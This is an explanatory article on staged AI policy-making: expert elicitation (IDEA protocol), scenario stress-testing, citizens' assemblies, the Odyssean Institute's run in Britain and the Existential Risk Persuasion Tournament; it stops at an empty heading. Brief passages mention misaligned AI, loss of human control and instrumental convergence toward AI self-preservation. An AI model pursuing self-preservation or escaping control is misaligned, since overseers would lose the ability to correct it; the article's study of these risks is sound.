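# Expert deliberation on AI risk followed by public testing of policy options against scenarios

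## What the method is and why its stages are joined

Expert deliberation followed by public testing prepares policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in stages. Experts assess the risks by a set procedure. Analysts test how several policy options would perform in many possible futures. A panel of ordinary people studies the results and recommends a course of action, and a public authority responds. The stages developed separately, in fields as different as environmental health, water planning and abortion law. *The Odyssean Process* (Odyssean Institute, 2023) proposed joining them, chiefly for catastrophic risks. When a reader asked for precedents, the institute replied, "No one has combined all three components yet." It has since begun a first attempt, on AI in Britain.

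### A labelling rule, from first estimate to official reply

Suppose a government is considering whether to make news publishers label content produced with AI. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, list such a rule among the measures that lay people proposed to them. The rest of the example, including its numbers, is invented.

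The government begins with an expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. Twenty specialists in media, elections and machine learning estimate the chance that AI-made stories will mislead a tenth of voters before the next election. Their answers range from 5% to 60%. After reading one another's reasons, they revise their estimates, and the range narrows to 10–40%. They also agree that a label's effect depends on how many publishers comply and how many readers notice and heed it, but they cannot agree on a figure for either.

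So instead of choosing one, the analysts write a very small model, in which the share of misleading encounters that the rule averts equals compliance multiplied by attention. With ten values for each factor, from 10% to 100%, the model yields 100 simulated futures, each a run under one set of assumptions. If the government wants to avert at least a quarter of misleading encounters, the rule succeeds in 48 futures and fails in 52. Inspections that keep compliance at 60% or above raise the successes to 66. But in the 20 futures where no more than a fifth of readers heed a label, the rule fails even when every publisher complies. This result is more useful to the government than the totals, because it shows that inspections cannot make the rule succeed when too few readers heed the labels.

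The results then go to a lay panel, a group of non-experts who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The organisers choose the members by lot (sortition), usually balancing the panel by age, sex, region and similar traits. The panel has to decide whether sparing some voters a false story is worth the expense to small newspapers and the suspicion that a label may cast on an honest article that a machine only translated. More model runs could not settle this question. The panel recommends labels on synthetic images and audio only, with inspections and a review after two years. The ministry may adopt this recommendation, reject it with reasons, cite it in a speech or do nothing. What an authority does with a panel's output is called uptake.

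### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

The experts in the example made a forecast, meaning they gave a probability that a defined event would happen before a set date. Real forecasts about AI take the same form. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if current practice continues. Checking a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts and known outcomes, and there are few of either for catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

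A scenario describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, contains five, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is mild, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office gives no likelihoods, and it could not simply divide 100% among the five, because the real future may mix elements of several or move from one to another. Policymakers use a scenario to consider whether a policy would still work in that future.

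The 100 runs of the labelling model are closer to scenarios than to forecasts. The rule succeeded in 48 of them. This does not mean it has a 48% chance of success, as readers can easily assume, because nobody has shown that the 100 combinations are equally likely.

Analysts turn from forecasts to scenarios when they face deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research institute that developed much of the method, defines this as when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. The labelling rule could meet all three conditions. Even the multiplication might be wrong, for instance if the rule led readers to trust any story without a label, including the false ones it missed.

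*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI policy as a whole belongs in this category. Training error falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but the particular abilities a model gains are harder to predict. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, when earlier models had solved 2% and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected that AI would take years to solve them. AI systems also change what they measure, as when algorithms that predict house prices influence those prices. And a small defect in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. Regulators therefore have to choose between acting before they understand a system's effects and waiting until it may be too late to intervene. The pace of change also shows in the scenarios themselves,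 since the Government Office for Science developed its previous set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

Probabilities can still be useful. In the parallel dispute over climate change, some researchers argue that when experts withhold probabilities, everyone else supplies their own, less well informed ones. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns instead that predictions made under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. A workable middle course is to treat each expert's probabilities as one more set of assumptions and check whether the preferred policy changes with them. If the labelling rule looks sensible at both 10% and 40%, the experts need not resolve their disagreement first. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion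 that public governance "cannot depend on one forecast" of progress to 2030.

### What each stage supplies, and where it is weak

Experts deliberate first because they know more than the public and because decisions often cannot wait for conclusive evidence. In *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) describe the result of an elicitation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that can serve as a provisional basis for policy until more research is done. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for doing the science. A good procedure removes some errors. In a Delphi study, for example, experts answer anonymously, so reputation has less influence, and in rounds, so people who misread a definition can correct their answers.

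Other faults remain after the procedure. Knol and colleagues point out that experts' own values enter their answers when a question leaves room for judgement. No one chose these experts to represent the public, and Barnett and colleagues cite research in which different stakeholder groups identified and rated risks quite differently. One reader of the Odyssean Institute's proposal argued that the quality of a person's reasoning predicts accuracy better than expertise in the field does. If that is right, an elicitation should recruit skilled forecasters as well as specialists.

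Each expert may have a view on labels, but few can work out in their heads what follows from 100 combinations of assumptions. A model can calculate this, though a single run can hide one decisive assumption. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case from 2007, when the United States Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that renewal saved money at almost any other level of compensation. The many runs exposed the assumption only because the analysts had thought to vary it, and more runs cannot reveal the effect of a factor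 that nobody puts into the model.

Lay panels are needed to judge how much harm to one group justifies how much burden on another, because neither experts nor modellers have any special authority to do so. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a large lay panel that organisers choose by lot to resemble the population. In 2026 the University of Edinburgh reported on a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI in Britain, and cited a survey in which 60% of British adults felt they lacked meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Smaller panels use similar selection methods. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023), the panel's organiser worked with the Sortition Foundation, which specialises in choosing participants by lot.

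A panel knows mostly what its organisers arrange for it to hear. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence what panels recommend. Whether that influence is undue depends on the panel's design. It is strongest when time is short, the choice of experts is opaque and the subject is highly technical, as it will be for most panels on AI. Panels with more time, rival experts and neutral facilitators reinterpreted what they heard and reached their own judgements. *Generative learning*, from the British public participation charity Involve, similarly recommends that members set their own questions and choose at least some of the witnesses.

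### Three practices called a stress test

A stress test checks how a policy option performs across different futures, including bad ones. The term covers three practices that yield very different kinds of evidence.

The least demanding way to test policies is a group discussion. The British government's worksheet *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) describes a workshop of about two and a half hours. Groups, ideally one for each of four scenarios, spend an hour deciding whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. A companion template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), provides a grid for recording the verdict on each option in each scenario. *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a similar two-hour session that the Environment Agency ran on its monitoring plans. Such a session can reveal an overlooked problem in an afternoon, but its verdicts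 are the participants' opinions. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warns of confirmation bias, and the British worksheet tells facilitators to stop groups from altering a scenario to make a policy work better in it. The Danish Technological Institute, in a study for the European Parliament that included a pilot on robotics and AI, found no ready-made system for stress-testing EU policies but saw value in testing laws against a few well-chosen low-probability, high-impact events.

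Robust decision making replaces the conversation with a computer model and runs it hundreds or thousands of times. Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis backward, because the analysts start from a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, while a conventional study starts from a prediction and derives the best plan. They tested a southern California water agency's long-range plan in 200 futures, and it missed its cost goal in 120. Most of the failures came from a combination of three conditions: less rain, less water seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate on imported supplies. A workshop would have had trouble finding this combination, since none of the three conditions caused the failures alone. The result is only as reliable as the model of the water system, which the analysts could at least base on known physical relationships.

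Barnett and colleagues use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in place of both the workshop and the physical model. A language model first rewrites a short story about an AI harm as though a set of policies were in force. A model that the researchers aligned with lay people's ratings then scores the severity and reach of the harm in both versions, and the drop in the scores counts as the policies' benefit. This method can search a vast number of policy combinations, but the researchers say that it measures the harm people would perceive in a story, not actual harm. A labelling rule, for example, could score well because it sounds effective in the story.

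### Why join them, and who has

The argument for joining the stages is that each fills a gap in another. Experts tell the modellers what to vary, the modellers show the panel where an option fails, and the panel makes the value judgements that experts and modellers should not make among themselves. Robust decision making already includes part of this idea as "deliberation with analysis", in which the parties to a decision set goals, analysts test options, and the parties reconsider their goals in light of the results. But those parties are usually officials and interested groups, not people chosen by lot.

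If the same experts choose the risks, advise the modellers and brief the panel, joining the stages can also carry one early mistake through all of them, so that three separate checks appear to have confirmed it. A reader of the Odyssean Institute's proposal raised a version of this worry. He wrote that ordinary people can follow one another's arguments but may be unable to check sophisticated statistics, so whoever controls the model could neutralise the democratic part of the process. He suggested giving the panel several rival teams of modellers, or control over the modelling. The institute replied that the public would deliberate alone before seeing the experts' findings, and would learn about the limits of the models. This protects the panel's values from early influence but does less to help the panel check the models, for which rival teams seem the better remedy.

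Another reader doubted that assemblies suit catastrophic risks, since their best-known successes concern moral questions such as abortion. The institute replied persuasively that deciding whom to protect, and which risks to run for which benefits, is also a moral question. The reader had also asked how much the combination improves decisions and which parts could be cut to save time, but there was no completed case from which to answer.

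Most projects still contain only one or two of the stages that organisers can supply themselves.

| Case | Experts assess risks | Options meet many futures | Lay people weigh results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssean Process on AI in Britain | Yes, foresight exercises | Planned, through modelling of linked risks | Yes, a citizens' assembly |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest | Yes, forecasts | No | No |
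| Saeri and colleagues | Yes, a Delphi study | No; experts compare futures with and without mitigation | No |
| Three expert panels on AI policy | Experts judge the options | No model runs | No |
| Colorado River study | No formal elicitation | Yes, a computer model | No |
| Barnett and colleagues | Only the costs of options | Yes, language-model ratings | Ratings, without a panel's deliberation |
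| Lay panels in Britain and Switzerland | Experts inform the panel | No model runs | Yes |
| Government Office for Science | Yes, workshops | Written scenarios for departments to use | No |

Only one case tests policy options with a detailed model of a physical system, a river. AI policy has no comparably established model. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes building a shared one so that AI governance groups could test their policies against thousands of generated scenarios.

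## The Odyssean Process and its citizens' assembly on AI in Britain

The Odyssean Institute is a small research charity that Giuseppe Dal Pra founded in 2022. The process it designed includes all three stages, but so far only the expert stage has produced public results, in a 2024 scan of catastrophic risks. A first run of the whole process, on AI, began with expert exercises in February 2026 and was due to end that November with a citizens' assembly in Britain. A search on 6 December 2026 found no results from the assembly.

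### The design of 2023

The Odyssean Institute presented its process on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. The first reader to comment could not tell what the process would involve, so he offered a guess, using a new metro line as an example. Twelve people in a room would propose colours, and 100 randomly picked citizens would discuss them and vote. The institute accepted this as broadly accurate and filled in the steps. Experts would begin with a horizon scan, a structured search for new or neglected issues, and would compare metro redesigns that had measurably succeeded. The citizens would then work out what they valued, which solutions they could imagine and what they were unsure of. Finally, citizens and analysts would use models to develop courses of action that met several criteria at once. The institute would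 not use the process just to choose colours, because it reserves it for catastrophic risks and "wicked" problems, which have no agreed definition or clean solution.

The middle stage uses exploratory modelling, which involves running a model many times under varied assumptions, as in the labelling example. The institute distrusts models that give a single best picture of a system, because people often use them to confirm what they already believe. To save time, it planned to look for existing open-access models before building its own. Other researchers may already have examined such a model, but its makers built it to answer a different question, and anything they left out will also be missing when others use it.

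The Odyssean Institute cited precedents for each stage: the World Health Organization's expert elicitations, Dutch plans for the Rhine delta that look more than 40 years ahead, and public deliberation in Ireland, Taiwan and the United States. In a funding application in late 2023, the institute said it had also recruited a specialist for each stage. Bonnie Wintle had co-authored leading experiments on the elicitation method, Jan Kwakkel was a leading academic in exploratory modelling, and Kaela Scott had been a director at Involve.

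The institute also wants findings to inform earlier stages, though its accounts of the order of the stages differ. In the metro example, the experts go first. Four days later, the institute described an alternative it had discussed with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs public deliberations. In this version, the citizens first deliberate alone. Analysts would use the citizens' values to help decide what the models should optimise, and the experts' findings would come in only afterwards. In the funding application, the experts again came first and the assembly last, with modelling linking the two.

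Citizens who go first may have learned too little to produce much that a modeller can use. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* made this complaint about a project in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered rules for a chatbot from American crowd workers. The results included "AI should be more convenient". The institute blamed the organisers, who it thought had given participants too little context. Its own citizens would need some teaching before their first session on AI risk, and whoever taught them would already have some influence over them.

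### How the IDEA protocol works

The institute chose the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", for the expert stage. The protocol grew out of the Australian government's requests for better decisions on biosecurity. Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives full instructions, written for conservation but meant for other sciences too.

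The organisers recruit about 10 to 20 people, since a group improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12 members. They look for variety in age, background and specialism. Publications, experience and colleagues' recommendations help them find candidates, but are very poor predictors of who will judge well. The best guide is a person's record on closely related questions, which organisers seldom have.

Next they write questions that fix the time, the place and the unit of measurement, so that every expert answers the same question. For the probability of a single event, an expert gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. For a quantity, the expert then also states how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it.

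The experts then investigate and answer in private. They may consult anyone outside the group but not one another, and at a distance this takes about two weeks. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until the later discussion, because experts can anchor even on irrelevant numbers. (The same reasoning supports letting citizens deliberate before they see an expert scan.)

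Since one expert may be 50% confident and another 100%, the analyst converts all the intervals to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper bounds, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the new bounds are:

- lower: B − (B − L) × S/C
- upper: B + (U − B) × S/C

In a hypothetical example, three experts estimate the percentage of readers who heed a label on AI-made news, and the analyst converts their answers to 80%.

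| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 4 to 52 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 20 to 50 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 6 to 18 |
| Group average | | | 20 | | 10 to 40 |

Expert A was unsure, so A's interval widens, while C's narrows. Experts have to state a confidence level, even though the analyst then overrides it, because stating one made people less overconfident in an earlier experiment.

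The group now sees everyone's answers under code names and discusses them. A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true figure high or low. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate. The analyst averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds, leaving out anyone who dropped out after the first round.

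Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the individual estimates next to the average. B's and C's intervals in the table do not overlap, but the group's range of 10 to 40 makes their disagreement look like mild uncertainty. In the labelling model, a rule that has to avert a quarter of misleading encounters fails at every level of compliance if C is right. At B's best guess of 30%, it succeeds once nine publishers in ten comply. A modeller who received only the average of 20% would conclude that the rule always fails, and would miss the case in which inspections could make it succeed.

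Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation itself takes two to six weeks for up to 30 questions. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method remotely on questions in natural resource management. The pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved the answers further. However, large comparisons that drew on 73 elicitations found that a simple average performs poorly next to a method that fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers before combining them. Hemming and colleagues keep the average for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

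They also limit the protocol to questions of fact, which suits a design that leaves value judgements to an assembly. Facts and value judgements are hard to separate when the subject is AI. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which used a modified IDEA protocol for AI and human enhancement, covers a field where specialists disagree even about what counts as AI. Discussion can settle a definition, but the paper also warns that methods of this kind can overstate how impartial experts are, and that researchers may differ greatly in their outlook on AI progress.

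### The horizon scan of 2024

Organisers have to adapt the IDEA protocol for horizon scanning, because a standard IDEA exercise produces numbers and a horizon scan produces a list of issues. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 38 participants for novel, plausible and high-impact issues, and received 83. The participants scored these anonymously out of 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of each one before. They discussed the top 41 at a workshop, then scored them again to reach a final 20. Kemp and colleagues did not rank the 20, because a ranking would have made small differences in score look more precise than they were.

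Such a score combines likelihood, impact and novelty, so nobody can check it against later events as they could a probability. It also depends on who takes part. A similar scan in 2017, with 27 people from Britain and the United States, produced a substantially different list. Kemp and colleagues attributed the difference to a more diverse group, better methods, a broader definition of the field and new research. Still, scans can give useful warning. In conservation, they identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before these drew public attention.

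The Odyssean Institute held its own horizon scan in March 2024, as the first step towards modelling and an assembly. It asked experts about "new and neglected systemic tipping points" that might lead essential systems to fail in a cascade and so spread a global catastrophe. The institute expected 33 experts, but Jehn, who took part, counts 32 in *What could go wrong?* (2025). The experts submitted 96 global issues that they thought were going unnoticed, then cut these to the 15 that the majority considered most important. Dal Prá, Chan and colleagues published the list as *A Horizon Scan of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

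Three of the 15 issues join AI or autonomy to weapons. Militaries are building AI into nuclear systems, which leaves less time for human judgement and creates openings for cyberattacks that could cause an accidental launch. AI is making biological weapons easier to develop. And autonomous weapons are spreading without adequate oversight, which blurs the point at which countries are at war. Five more concern politics and knowledge:

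- generative AI that makes fact and fiction hard to tell apart
- a wider decline in the ability to make decisions from accurate information
- surveillance states with facial recognition and biometrics
- indebted and distrusted governments that can no longer respond to disasters
- environmental damage that pushes people towards authoritarian politics

Four concern the climate: displaced populations, extreme heat in the tropics, an ocean that absorbs less carbon, and the rapid warming that would follow if a programme to dim sunlight suddenly stopped. The remaining three are network failures in food supply, in trade hubs, and among satellites, where one collision could set off others.

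None of the 15 issues, as Jehn describes them, is the loss of human control over an AI system, which many specialists regard as the gravest AI risk. This is probably because the question was about neglected issues. Jehn cites a review of 31 books and 7 reports that placed AI among the most frequently mentioned catastrophic risks. A government would therefore be wrong to read the scan as a list of the largest risks. The scan also identifies problems rather than policies, so somebody still has to propose options before a modeller can run them. In the metro example, citizens propose the options. In the funding application, the institute expected them to come from the expert exercise and the modelling.

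Luke Kemp and Constantin Arnscheidt, who sat on the institute's academic board, and Dan Hoyer, one of its trustees, helped write the paper. They are qualified, and some of them may have helped organise the scan rather than score issues. But a panel that overlaps with the organiser's own advisers is less independent than one an outside body recruits, and any blind spot they share would carry into the later stages.

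### What the institute planned to spend

In its late-2023 application on the charitable funding site Manifund, the institute estimated that the expert panel would cost about £12,000 and the assembly around £50,000. The whole pilot was to take 12 months and cost $50,000 to $100,000. The institute called £50,000 a lower estimate and said a full assembly usually costs £20,000 to £200,000. For 100 members, £50,000 is £500 each to cover recruitment, travel, payment, venues and facilitators, so the institute would have needed either a smaller group or a lot of unpaid help. It gave no separate figure for modelling, which would presumably have come out of staff time.

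The institute's income was smaller still. Before raising money for the horizon scan, it had received £10,000 from one private donor, and Dal Pra had received $10,000 to attend a residency. The institute raised £9,000 for the scan and asked for about $3,000 more. If the additional $3,000 covered the remaining expenses, the scan cost a little over £11,000, close to the estimate.

In March 2024 the institute put the chance of scaling up and completing the second and third steps at 75%. It gave a 60% chance that its contacts with Taiwan, Oman and British politicians would lead to better decision procedures in government. Neither forecast had a deadline, so nobody can score them. A commenter on the same page doubted that a new organisation with little money should attempt so many projects. A study of trade after a nuclear war and an international resilience network were also under way. Dal Pra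 replied that the scan was almost complete, that the projects shared their research and that the team had 14 members. The doubt was reasonable, because the modelling and the assembly do not seem to have followed the 2024 scan. The institute later described its AI project as the first iteration of the process, but that project began with new expert exercises on a different subject.

### The run on AI in 2026

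The Odyssean Institute announced in 2026 that experts had done foresight exercises on AI risk in February. It was then approaching what it called the main phase, a National Citizens' Assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, due to end in November. It was also recruiting fellows for "causal loop modelling of interconnected risks", seeking more money, and making a documentary for early 2027 so that others could repeat the method.

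| Stage | 2023 design | 2024 scan | 2026 run on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Horizon scan and IDEA protocol | Done; 96 issues cut to 15 | Exercises held in February; no results found |
| Modelling | Many runs under different assumptions | None found | Causal-loop modelling, with fellows still to recruit |
| Citizens | Assembly that weighs options and decides | None found | Assembly due to end in November; no results found |

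As of 6 December 2026, searches had also not turned up the assembly's size, how the organisers recruited its members, who funded it, any scenarios or any official response. They had found no independent confirmation that the assembly finished on time. A report can take more than a few weeks to write, so the lack of information is only weak evidence of failure. But nobody can yet cite the run as proof that the three stages work together.

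Causal-loop modelling differs from the method in the 2023 design. A modeller draws the factors in a system and joins them with arrows, each marked to show whether more of one factor leads to more or less of another. Faster releases by one AI company may push its rivals to hurry, which pushes the first company to go faster still, forming a reinforcing loop. Faster releases may also cause accidents that lead to tighter rules and slow everyone down, forming a balancing loop. Analysts can use the diagram to see that a policy aimed at one risk will worsen another, but it has no quantities, so it cannot show in how many futures a policy fails. For that, they would have to put numbers on the arrows and run the model under many assumptions, and the institute has not announced that they did. Without this step, the process on AI would include experts, a map of risks and a lay panel, but no stress test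 of policy options.

The assembly's members may also have met before the modelling was ready for them. The institute was still looking for modellers when the main phase was near, and it described their product as an automated, reproducible resource for AI safety researchers and policymakers.

By the institute's own standard, an assembly also needs authority. Its blog post criticised OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme, which funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views, because the company kept every decision for itself. The institute argued that participation without enforceable structures turns into market research. It named no British ministry or parliamentary committee that had agreed to respond to its own assembly, so this assembly too may only be able to advise. There was little sign of public pressure for a binding assembly. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an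 urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a petition for an official assembly with binding results, which closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. A petition for compulsory watermarks on AI output, listed beside it, had 3,084 signatures. The proposal that the University of Edinburgh published in 2026 came out of a separate one-day event and has no evident link to the Odyssean assembly.

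### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

The reader who feared that whoever controls the models could steer the assembly compared the process with the *Planungszelle* (planning cell), a German form of lay panel. He suggested using rival teams of modellers and having citizens agree on the procedure before it begins.

The institute promised to teach members the limits of the models. It also replied that specialists already guard against mistaking a model for reality, that some questions need no model, and that the assembly would make the final decision. Most of this is sensible, but it does not address the problem. A general warning about models does not help anyone find the fault in a particular one, and making the final decision matters less if a hidden assumption has already narrowed the choices.

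Members with no training in statistics can find such a fault if the analysts are in the room and the model runs quickly enough for members to ask for changes and see the results. In the labelling model, someone might ask whether readers would come to trust unlabelled stories more. If the analysts deduct ten percentage points from the rule's benefit to allow for this, the rule succeeds in 37 futures out of 100 instead of 48. A causal-loop diagram is even easier to challenge, because anyone can point at an arrow and ask for the evidence. Neither method would be enough for a large borrowed model, and the panel would need the second team that the reader proposed.

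Hemming and colleagues largely agree on credentials with the reader who valued sound reasoning above expertise. The institute answered that broad and diverse groups of experts can still contribute, and that the statistical methods the reader preferred break down for rare collapses, which provide few data to learn from. That is true, but the same lack of data prevents anyone from checking the experts. Health care offers some encouragement, since a long-running Delphi study there had assessed 14 of 18 issues accurately, according to a review cited in the national security scan. The best available remedy, suggested by Hemming and colleagues, is to try the experts on test questions with known answers. The institute could do this cheaply, for instance with questions about AI benchmarks or new laws that will resolve within months.

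The same reader gave a second reason to doubt that assemblies suit catastrophic risks. He wrote that British planning is already quite democratic but produces bad results, because neighbours feel the disturbance of a new building more keenly than society feels its benefits. The institute replied that repeated rounds among experts, modellers and citizens would take those wider effects into account, and that a broad sample of the public is less beholden to vested interests than a political party is. Selection by lot answers much of the planning example, since the people who object to a building are mostly those who live beside it. It helps less with AI, because a catastrophe could harm people in other countries and people not yet born. A British lottery cannot select them, so someone would have to represent their interests in the evidence the assembly hears.

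He also asked how such a slow process could help in an emergency like Covid, when many poor decisions come from lack of time. The institute answered that governments should do this work beforehand. Taiwan had built its testing and tracing system after the SARS epidemic, so it could act quickly when Covid came. An assembly would take a few months, and modelling could run at the same time. But the stages were joined so that each could use the others' results, and the more they overlap, the less they can do this.

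Preparation also goes out of date faster for AI than for floods. If the process ran to schedule, assembly members were deliberating in November on expert assessments from February, and AI can change a lot in nine months. The institute priced the expert panel at £12,000 and the assembly at £50,000, so it could afford to consult the experts again shortly before the citizens meet.

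## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the expert forecasts that followed it

Consulting the experts again just before a citizens' assembly would give its members newer forecasts, but the experts might still disagree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested on a large scale whether discussion brings forecasters' estimates of AI risk closer together. It included only the expert stage. Specialists and skilled forecasters estimated risks and argued about them for months, but nobody tested policy options, and members of the public only answered a survey.

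### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the economist Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's leaders. Karger recalled that many people were citing estimates of existential risk from a book by one philosopher, Toby Ord, and that he could find no systematic survey of a large group.

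The institute recruited 169 people. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters earn the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence agency. Their record comes from short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, not from forecasts of technology over a century.

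The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages. They defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Every participant forecast the chance of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

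Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the teams read one another's forecasts and arguments, and members could update once more.

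Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. Questions about 2100 resolve too late for such prizes to work. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a design paper from before the tournament, proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions. It gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can yet check, but if the whole group is wrong, it rewards whoever best predicts the error. To reward persuasion, the organisers also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful.

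### Four months of argument, little agreement

The table gives the median estimates for 2100 from the interview and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the AI rows, the experts are only AI specialists.

| Risk by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
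| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI, first private forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from AI, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |

On extinction from AI, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, mainly because the experts halved their estimate. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' changed less, from 12 to about 8. The ratio matters to an analyst who multiplies probability by damage, but a government that wants to keep a risk below a threshold such as 5% needs the absolute figures. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence, because news about AI safety during those months may have moved the experts more than their opponents' arguments did. Few people changed their minds on most questions.

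The groups agreed on some points. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both also expected advanced AI within decades, the experts by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed more about how much and how fast AI would change the world than about what it would be able to do. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

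Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that forecasts moved little because participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed. If they had weighed the evidence methodically, they should have learned from one another. Seeking confirmation would hinder learning most on distant questions, where no result will soon prove a forecaster wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

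Participants who commented under the institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting over a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. In some unproductive exchanges, an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

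The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that gave participants more opportunity for discussion. Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI worked together, and Karger estimates that they spent 50 to 100 hours each. The "concerned" group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups hardly converged, although Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments well by the end. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found was expected to narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by about one point.

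The project did locate the disagreement more precisely. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as the loss of half the population, within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. So a large part of the dispute is about timing. The rest seems to come from broader views of how fragile the world is and how well regulators respond to danger, which a few months of debate about AI are unlikely to change.

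Some experts may also lack basic information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Teaching might change the minds of experts who don't know such concepts, but it would do less for people like the 22 collaborators, who already knew the arguments.

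### How accurate the forecasts have been

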